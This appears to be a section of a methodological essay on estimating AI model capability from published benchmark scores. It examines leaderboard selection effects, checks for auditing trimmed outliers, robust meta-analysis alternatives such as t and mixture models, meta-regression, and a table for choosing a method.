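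Estimates of the gain from picking the best of several versions differ. Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulation's variance was chosen arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The experiment with identical models allows a rough check. If the published intervals are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and picking the best of 27 equal versions would add about 22 points. The gain shrinks with more votes per version, so Arena's figure is plausible for well-tested models, but a gain of 100 points from luck alone is implausible. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

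The versions usually do differ. Two variants of a larger model that Singh and colleagues submitted scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. If the higher-scoring variant is really better and the company releases it, its higher score is not an error. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one the public can use.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions and receive the results privately. If a company releases a model it tested this way, the score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but the scores of the unreleased versions stay private. Most benchmarks have no new votes, so if a developer runs a fixed set of questions five times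 and reports the best run, the luck stays in the published score.

Selective publication can narrow the spread of scores as well as raise their average. Suppose honest results for a model would have a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 3 points, but developers publish only those above 78. The published scores would then average 80.4, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If an outside evaluator then publishes 76, that score is well within the normal range of honest results, but it lies 2.4 standard deviations below the published average, so a trimmed fit would discard it first.

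Statistical corrections for missing scores exist but don't yet work well here. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied one to an archived copy of Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results from research papers. The correction fits one equation for the score and another for whether anyone reported it. The correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations indicates whether reported scores are unusually high or low. In 8 of 13 fits, this correlation was exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. In other fits, it was 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. A usable correction would need a variable that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself, and the paper suggests conference page limits as a candidate.

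Ho and colleagues tested for selective reporting and found no significant effect, but they compared only nine benchmarks that leading developers report with ten that those developers don't, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

### Better elicitation

In the earlier ten-report example, eight reports lay between 75 and 81, and two evaluators with a faulty provider got 60. Suppose instead that those two evaluators got 92 because they gave the model better tools and more room to reason. The average of all ten is then 80.8. The trimmed estimate is still 78.0, with the same between-report spread of zero and the same narrow interval. The likelihood uses squared distance, so the method discards scores far above the others just as it discards scores far below them.

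Whether 78 is the right estimate depends on the target. It is right for a fixed-setup score if the eight evaluators used that setup. For the typical score across the setups in use, 80.8 is better, because two of the ten evaluators used a different setup. For the best-elicited score, 78 is 14 points too low, and the analysis has discarded the only two reports that were close.

Published descriptions seldom give enough detail to tell whether a high score comes from better elicitation or from a fault. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared what developers disclose about their tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Many of the model reports give some basic information about elicitation, but readers may need more to judge whether the results approximate what the model can do or whether a more tailored effort would have changed them. An analyst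 who finds an unexplained score of 92 has the same problem, and no good reason to assume that this score is the mistake.

### Specialized models

When an analyst pools scores across benchmarks, an outlier is a score far from what the model's general capability predicts. A model that is unusually good at one kind of task will therefore look like an outlier on every benchmark of that kind. Ho and colleagues found this pattern in the gaps between predicted and actual scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

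Other analyses of much the same data have found this pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a general dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores. The main pattern in the rest is strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics, which is typical of Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the coding advantage in most generations of Claude, including recent ones. The weakness at mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one index point of their general scores.

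A transcription error or a bad provider wouldn't recur in one direction over several generations of models. Some of Claude's coding advantage could still come from the setup rather than the model, for example if its scores tend to come from better scaffolds. Pooling several coding benchmarks, as Epoch does, makes a fault in any one of them a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a scaffold advantage that all of them share.

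An invented model with eight benchmark scores illustrates how trimming such scores can change a capability estimate. Six of its scores are 50%, as its general capability would predict, and two coding scores are 75%. Under the capability formula of Ho and colleagues, with all slopes set to 1, a fit to all eight scores puts the model 0.25 units higher than a fit to the six, equivalent to about five and a half months of progress at the frontier. In the full fit, the coding scores are 19 percentage points above the curve. If typical misses are about 10 points, only around 6% of reports would be that far from the curve, so a fit that trims 10% would probably remove both coding scores, and the estimate would no longer reflect the model's strength in coding.

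The six remaining scores might better predict performance on tasks other than coding. But relying on them is a choice about what to estimate, and the analyst should make that choice explicit. One way is to fit a separate capability for each domain, as Epoch does for software engineering and mathematics. Another is to give each developer's models an extra term for coding benchmarks, if there are enough reports to estimate it.

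### What a faulty report can still show

Even a report with a known fault can contain information about the target. Suppose five evaluators use a plain scaffold and report scores near 50. A sixth uses a much better scaffold, but through a provider that cuts off some of the answers, and gets 60. The 60 doesn't accurately measure either setup, and it doesn't belong in an average. But cutting off answers almost always lowers a score. Allowing for chance error, the model can therefore reach at least 60 with the better scaffold, which is higher than we would expect from any of the five sound reports.

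The same reasoning works in reverse for faults that raise scores. If a scorer ignored unreadable answers and the model still got only 40%, the properly scored result can't be higher than 40%. So an analyst who knows whether a fault raises or lowers scores can report the discarded score as a bound beside the pooled estimate.

### Auditing the discarded reports

Several checks can show whether a trimmed fit has discarded erroneous reports or informative ones. No published standard specifies what result should make an analyst abandon trimming, so the stopping rules here are judgements.

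#### Listing every discarded report with its cause

The analyst first looks up the source of each discarded report and records why it differs from the rest. The table shows an invented example of these notes for an analysis of the typical score.

| Discarded score | What the source shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The logs contain answers cut off in mid-sentence | Fault confirmed |
| 61 | Same provider and same week, but no logs | Fault likely, re-run if possible |
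| 92 | Better tools and a longer output limit, with complete logs | Sound report of a different setup |
| 70 | No description of the setup | Cause unknown |

When two parties' scores diverge, *Evaluation Cards* lists the recorded settings that differ between them, which is a useful place to start looking for the cause. Most of those settings are blank in the database, however, so the cause will often have to be recorded as unknown.

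An analyst can easily find something odd about almost any report once the fit has discarded it. The analyst should therefore examine a similar number of kept reports in the same way, preferably with help from someone who doesn't know which reports the fit discarded. If the kept reports have just as many cut-off answers and undocumented settings, these can't be why the discarded reports stand out.

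Analysts should stop trimming if any discarded report turns out to be a sound measurement of the target, like the 92 in the table. They should also stop if most of the discarded reports have no documented fault, or if the kept reports have the same faults about as often. They can still exclude reports with confirmed faults, but they should name each one and exclude it before fitting the model.

#### Testing whether the source, date or setup predicts discarding

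If the discarded reports are isolated mistakes, they should be spread across different kinds of source. Other fields already run similar tests on their data. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) checked whether papers were more likely to state an AI method's computing requirements when the method had performed well. A chi-squared test on a sample of 1,122 results showed no sign of this (p = 0.81). *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) used a logistic regression, adjusted for model scale and year, to compare how often preprints and papers with a named venue report an improvement.

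An exact test can check whether the fit discards one kind of source more readily than another. In an invented analysis of 60 first-party and 60 third-party reports, the fit discards 12, ten of them third-party. The test gives a p-value of 0.03, so the fit is probably discarding third-party reports more readily. This doesn't show which side is right, because outside evaluators may use faulty providers more often, or developers may publish only their best results.

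The test is weak when there are few reports. A split of nine to three would have a p-value of 0.13, so a non-significant result provides little reassurance. With two discarded reports out of ten, the test is useless, and the analyst has to rely entirely on the list of causes. Several reports from one organisation can also share a single fault, in which case the analyst should count organisations instead of reports.

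The same test applies to dates, setups and, in a pooled analysis, combinations of developer and subject. If the fit discards mainly the newest reports, the majority may describe an old version of the harness, or the first weeks after release, when few providers ran the model properly. If it discards Claude's coding scores from several independent evaluators, those scores reflect a property of the model.

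If any of these features predicts which reports are discarded and no documented fault explains the link, the analyst should stop trimming and add the feature to the model. The model can then give separate estimates for developers and outside evaluators, or for old and new reports, so readers can see how far apart they are.

#### Comparing the two tails

By chance alone, about as many discarded reports should fall above the pooled estimate as below it. Nine or more out of ten would fall on the same side only about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for a split that uneven. In the vegetable analysis from the Burden of Proof studies, seven of the eight discarded observations were on the protective side. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

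Many faults lower benchmark scores, so a cluster of low discarded reports has an ordinary explanation that the analyst can often confirm from logs. There are fewer faults that raise scores, and better elicitation raises them too. If the target is the best-elicited score, the analyst should investigate each high report rather than let the fit discard it. For the other targets, a cluster of high reports without a confirmed fault is reason enough to stop, because the data probably come from two kinds of setup.

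#### Re-running a sample

The most convincing check is to rerun some of the discarded tests with the reported settings. One rerun is enough to check a large discrepancy. On GPQA-Diamond, repeated runs on the same questions have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference between a published score and a rerun has a standard error of about 2 points. If the published score is 92 but the setup really gives 78, the two scores will differ by about seven standard errors.

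The reports to re-run should be chosen at random and include some of the kept ones. If a discarded score reproduces, it is a real result for its setup, and the analyst should stop trimming until they have decided whether that setup belongs to the target. If a kept score fails to reproduce, the problem is worse, because the majority may share an error. A few failures among the discarded reports are weak evidence against the rest. If five randomly chosen discarded scores all fail to reproduce, as many as 45% of the discarded reports could still be sound, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

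Some re-runs are impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model or the source doesn't describe the setup. The analyst should count these as unknown, not as failures.

#### Fixing the rules beforehand

All of these checks leave room for judgement, which an analyst who has seen the scores can use to reach a favoured result. The analyst can guard against this by writing down the target, the trimming fraction, the faults that justify removal and the stopping rules before fitting anything. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* similarly recommends that developers publicly state in advance what evidence could indicate a substantially higher risk than expected. The equivalent for a pooled estimate is to state what a surprisingly high report would need to contain for the analyst to accept it.

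Preregistered plans are rare in AI evaluation. The database in *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to one, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. An analyst who already knows the scores can't write the trimming rules blind, but can develop them on half of the models and apply them unchanged to the other half. If the rules written in advance and the rules the analyst later came to prefer give different rankings, the main result should be the untrimmed estimate, with both trimmed versions beside it.

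## Methods that limit outliers without discarding them

A trimmed fit gives each report full weight or none, and the analyst decides in advance how many get none. Trimming works better for reports with obvious faults than for doubtful ones, such as a low score from an evaluator who didn't describe the setup. Several other methods reduce the influence of outlying reports without removing them, and analysts can use meta-regression to look for reasons the reports differ.

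### Soft weights

The simplest alternative is to shrink a report's weight as its distance from the centre grows. Lin and Lin do this with a weight of (3/r)² for any report whose standardized residual r exceeds 3. In the ten-report example, with a centre of 78 and a scale of 2.9, the two reports at 60 get a weight of 0.23 each. The pooled score is

(8 × 78 + 2 × 0.23 × 60) / (8 + 2 × 0.23) = 77.0,

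which is between the plain average of 74.4 and the trimmed estimate of 78.0. Repeating the calculation from each new mean brings it to 76.9, where it stays.

The choice of centre and scale matters more than the exact formula. Taking them from the ordinary random-effects fit would mask both 60s and leave them at full weight. Using the median of the ten scores, 77.5, as the centre and the known standard error, 2.9, as the scale avoids this and gives almost the same answer as a centre of 78.

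A report shifts the mean most when it is three standard deviations away, because beyond that its weight falls faster than its distance grows. Soft weights therefore protect the mean least against moderate faults. If the faulty provider had produced two scores of 68 instead of 60, each would keep 76% of its weight, and the pooled score would be 76.4, hardly better than the plain average of 76.0. Trimming two reports would give 78.0. But if the 68s were sound results from a weaker setup, an analyst estimating the typical score would want to keep them. Soft weights are the better choice when the analyst can't tell whether low scores are faulty or sound, or when there may be no bad reports.

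### t-distributed random effects

A random-effects model can use a t-distribution in place of the standard normal distribution. The t-distribution has heavier tails, so the model can include a distant report without much change to the mean or τ. The degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy the tails are. With a small ν, distant reports are not unusual under the model, and an infinite ν gives the normal distribution. Fitting the model estimates ν from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a trimming fraction.

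Beath (2016), in *metaplus*, describes an R package that gives the t-distribution to the setup effect u_i and keeps the chance error e_i normal. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution*, give it to the two together. Their version also covers a faulty run of an ordinary setup, and it has a simple formula for each report's weight:

(ν + 1) / (ν + δ_i²), with δ_i² = (y_i − μ)² / (s_i² + τ²).

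This factor multiplies the usual weight of 1 / (s_i² + τ²). Fitting the model to the ten reports by maximum likelihood gives a ν of about 1.3, a τ of zero and a pooled score of 77.7. Each report with a score of 60 gets about 3% of the weight of a report at the centre.

The protection depends on the estimated ν, because the breakdown point is at most 1/(ν + 1). This limit is 43% when ν is 1.3 and 17% when ν is 5. With trimming, the analyst sets the protection beforehand.

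Beath's example with an outlier pools ten studies of CDP-choline, a drug given to elderly people with memory problems. The estimated average benefit is 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.77) under the normal model and 0.19 (0.05 to 0.36) under the t model. A test based on simulated data without outliers supports the heavier tails (p = 0.001). But the estimated ν is about 0.5, and a t-distribution with a ν of 1 or less has no mean, so 0.19 is the centre of the distribution rather than its mean. The usual prediction interval doesn't apply either, because it needs a finite variance.

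### A mixture of ordinary and outlying reports

The other robust model in metaplus assumes two classes of report with the same mean μ. Ordinary reports have a between-report spread of τ₁, outlying reports have a larger spread τ₂, and a share π of all reports is outlying. Once the model is fitted, the probability that report i is outlying is

P_i = π f₂(y_i) / ((1 − π) f₁(y_i) + π f₂(y_i)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the normal densities for the two classes.

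For the ten reports, the maximum-likelihood fit has a π of 0.26, a τ₁ of zero and a τ₂ of 15.4. The two reports with scores in the 60s have probabilities of being outliers above 99.9%, the other eight have probabilities of 6% to 10%, and the pooled score is 77.8. In the CDP-choline data, one study has a probability of nearly 1 of being an outlier, and the estimated benefit is 0.19, the same as in the t model.

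These probabilities are the main advantage over trimming, because the analyst can use them to decide which reports to investigate first and to see how clearly each one stands out. They don't measure the chance that a report is faulty, since two sound reports of 92 from evaluators with better tools would also have probabilities near 1. The shared mean is also a weakness for benchmark scores, because it implies that outliers fall on both sides of it, while most software faults lower scores. With two bad reports out of ten, the bias is only 0.2 points, but it grows with the number of bad reports.

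Beath recommends the mixture when outliers are extreme, because the t model then fits poorly. Wang and colleagues find that both of metaplus's robust models can fail with gross outliers, and criticise the mixture's sensitivity to starting values. The package's manual, *Robust Meta-Analysis and Meta-Regression* (Beath, 2026), describes a safeguard in which the program starts with no outliers, tries each report as the only outlier, keeps the one that gives the best fit, and adds others until the fit stops improving. Beath says this is more reliable than random starts when outliers are few, but it can still miss the best combination.

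The outlier labels can also be less certain than the pooled estimate. *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution* (2024), the preprint of Wang and colleagues' paper, compares several models on 17 studies of deaths after hip fracture. Their t model and the mixture model both lower the pooled estimate from 1.36 to 1.25, but the t model flags one study as an outlier and the mixture model flags two. Wang and colleagues consider the second flag implausible.

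### Asymmetric trimmed means

Baker (2019), in *Outliers in meta-analysis*, keeps the idea of trimming but removes parts of studies. The method sets a lower bound B_L and an upper bound B_U, and it keeps each study in proportion to the chance that its true value lies between them:

P_i = Φ((B_U − y_i) / s_i) − Φ((B_L − y_i) / s_i).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing the study's error variance by P_i lowers its weight. In the ten-report example, a lower bound of 70 with no upper bound would keep 96% of the weight of the report at 75 and 0.03% of the weight of each report at 60, for a pooled score of 78.0.

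The program chooses how much to trim at each end by trying many combinations on 10,000 bootstrap data sets and picking the one for which the pooled estimate varies least. Because the two amounts can differ, the method handles faults that mostly lower scores better than the mixture does. But it relies on the most reproducible value being the right one, so copied scores would probably bias the estimate badly.

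Baker tested the method on eight medical and social-science data sets. In the CDP-choline data, it removed the outlier completely but also cut a study with a fairly large effect to 20% of its weight. The estimated benefit fell to 0.15, below the t and mixture results. Baker calls this "collateral damage". When there are few studies, the method can also trim data that contain no outliers. It trimmed an average of 5% from each end in ten simulated data sets of this kind and of the same size, and Baker suggests subtracting that amount as a correction.

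These methods can give very different estimates, as they do for trials of magnesium after heart attacks. Many small trials found a benefit, but ISIS-4, with 58,050 patients, did not. In Beath's analysis of 16 trials, the normal, t and mixture models all give a log odds ratio of −0.75, which roughly halves the odds of death. The t and mixture models find no outliers, presumably because the small trials vary so much that ISIS-4 doesn't stand out. Baker's method trims 78% from the side of the small trials and gives a log odds ratio of 0.05, or no benefit. This matches current medical opinion, though Baker says the match may be a coincidence. For benchmark scores, this means that a robust model can find no outliers even when most of the reports are biased.

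The method did worst on 64 studies of pravastatin, a cholesterol drug. It trimmed 99% from the lower end and raised the estimate from 29.5 to 35.4. The measured effect had declined over the years, and trimming left only the early, large results. A model that included each study's year could have used all 64.

### Explaining differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression adds known features of the reports to the random-effects model:

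y_i = μ + βx_i + u_i + e_i.

Here x_i might be 1 for reports that used a particular scaffold and 0 for the rest, and β is the average difference the scaffold makes. In the earlier variant of the ten-report example, trimming discarded two scores of 92 from evaluators with better tools. A meta-regression keeps them and estimates a score of 78.0 with the plain setup and 92.0 with the better tools, a difference of 14.0 points with a standard error of 2.3.

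An analyst can then use the figure that fits the target, such as 78.0 for a fixed-setup score with plain tools. To estimate the typical score, the analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each setup, and a single average may not describe any of them well. *The impact of using different random-effects models in meta-analysis* makes the same point about medical studies, where a mean of very different results may not represent any of the populations studied.

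Meta-regression can also be combined with a robust model. Beath analysed ten trials of exercise for depression, using trial length as the explanatory variable. The estimated benefit shrank by 0.208 units for each extra week under the normal model and by 0.211 under the mixture model. The mixture model also lowered the unexplained variance from 0.12 to zero by treating one unpublished dissertation as a likely outlier. The evidence for any outlier was borderline, with a p-value of 0.075 in one set of simulations and about 0.04 in a larger one.

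The data set has other features, such as whether assessors knew which patients had exercised, but Beath's manual says that using them seems excessive with so few studies. Benchmark reports are also few, so the analyst should choose one feature before looking at the scores to avoid a chance match, as may have happened in the vitamin A trials.

Missing setup details are the larger obstacle, because the publisher is often the only feature that every report gives. In an analysis of many models, a single β for each scaffold would also be wrong for most models, because scaffold effects differ so much between them.

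### Simulations with few studies

Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption*, compared 15 models on simulated medical trials in 22 scenarios, each with 1,000 data sets of 14 or 26 studies. The true effects followed a normal distribution, a skewed one, or a mixture of two groups containing 30% and 70% of the studies.

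The models differed little in how accurately they estimated the mean. When the between-study variance was large, all of them became less accurate, and metaplus's t and mixture models tended to do worse than the others. The standard normal model was no worse than the more complex ones in most scenarios. Of the 330 combinations of model and scenario, 44 failed to converge on at least 5% of their data sets.

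Extra simulations with only five studies gave similar results. When the variance was moderate, however, the most flexible models, which estimate how many groups the studies form, never converged. With more studies and two clearly separate groups, these models estimated the individual studies' effects best, which is relevant to benchmarks on which evaluators use two very different scaffolds.

Panagiotopoulou and colleagues recommend starting with the normal model and using the alternatives as sensitivity checks. That is sensible for small sets of benchmark reports, but they didn't simulate sets in which a few studies have gross errors and the rest agree. Their results therefore give little guidance on the ten-report example, where two reports give scores of 60 and the normal model is clearly worse. Zheng and colleagues did simulate gross errors, but not the kind that metaplus is designed to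 handle. Neither simulation shows which method is best for ten benchmark reports with two faulty ones.

### Modelling the variation in AI scores

Two 2026 papers model the variation in AI scores instead of removing it. Buran and Čadek study variation between repeated runs. They use a form of the Rasch model, which gives an agent's probability p of solving a task based on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. If runs were independent, the number of successes in n runs of a task would follow a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p).

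Their Beta-Binomial extension lets the chance of success vary around p, with a concentration parameter κ that controls how much. In the usual notation, the variance becomes

np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) / (κ + 1)).

A small κ means runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If κ were 4, the variance over 16 runs would be four times the binomial value, so the standard error would double.

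*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, found that a Beta-Binomial model fit better than a binomial one, as Buran and Čadek found on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. The Beta-Binomial model predicted held-out results better by 155 units of log predictive density (standard error 21). Allowing some vulnerabilities to separate strong and weak AI models more sharply than others did not improve the predictions further.

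The Beta-Binomial model doesn't identify bad reports, but it is worth using before any outlier method because it gives more realistic standard errors. If the true standard error in the ten-report example were 5.8 points instead of 2.9, the 60s would be about three standard errors out instead of six, and the evidence against them would be much weaker. Estimating κ requires results by task from repeated runs, which few reports include. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions when there are only a few runs, but its model doesn't account for shared question difficulty, so a pooled analysis still needs a separate term for question error.

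In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, using data from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Model architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type, including fine-tuning | 1.9% |
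| Combinations of these | 27.3% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% |

The benchmark's share of the variance mostly reflects difficulty, which an analyst can adjust for. Contributors account for about 15% of the variance that remains after removing that share. Contributors are defined by who submitted the model, so this figure includes differences in training data, computing power and tuning, and doesn't measure disagreement between evaluators of the same model. Hardy and colleagues point out that these differences are noise when comparing architectures but the object of study when comparing training methods. A trimmed fit can't make this distinction, because it uses only how far each score is from the others.

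Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by an estimated general ability, after accounting for these sources of variation. Their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Buran and Čadek's rankings barely changed, partly because they mainly adjusted the uncertainty, whereas Hardy and colleagues replaced the average score with a general ability that the benchmarks share.

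An analyst pooling published scores could use the same kind of model, with evaluators in place of contributors, to estimate how much of τ comes from differences between evaluators, provided many of them had tested overlapping sets of models. Hardy and colleagues had thousands of models but considered their data too sparse to interpret the more complex combinations individually.

### Choosing a method

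No published study compares these methods on benchmark reports, so the thresholds in the table are rough judgements. The counts exclude copied scores and reports with confirmed faults.

| Independent reports | What is known about the setups | Target quantity | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Anything | Any | Show the scores separately, or pool across benchmarks |
| 3 to 9 | Little | Typical score | Normal random-effects model, with soft weights as a check |
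| 3 to 9 | Most details | Fixed-setup score | Normal model, using only reports that match the setup |
| 10 or more | Little | Typical score | Mixture model, followed by an audit of the reports it flags |
| 10 or more | Little, but likely faults all lower scores | Typical score | Asymmetric trimmed mean, compared with the t model |
| 10 or more | Same setup, with a rough idea of how many reports have gross faults | Fixed-setup score | Trimmed likelihood |
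| 10 or more | One important feature, such as the scaffold | Fixed-setup or typical score | Meta-regression on that feature, with a t or mixture model as a check |
| Any number | Full details and logs for the highest scores | Best-elicited score | Highest score that survives a rerun, treated as a lower bound |
| Hundreds, across many models and benchmarks | Who ran each test | General capability | Capability model with a shared deviation for each source, plus soft weights or limited trimming |
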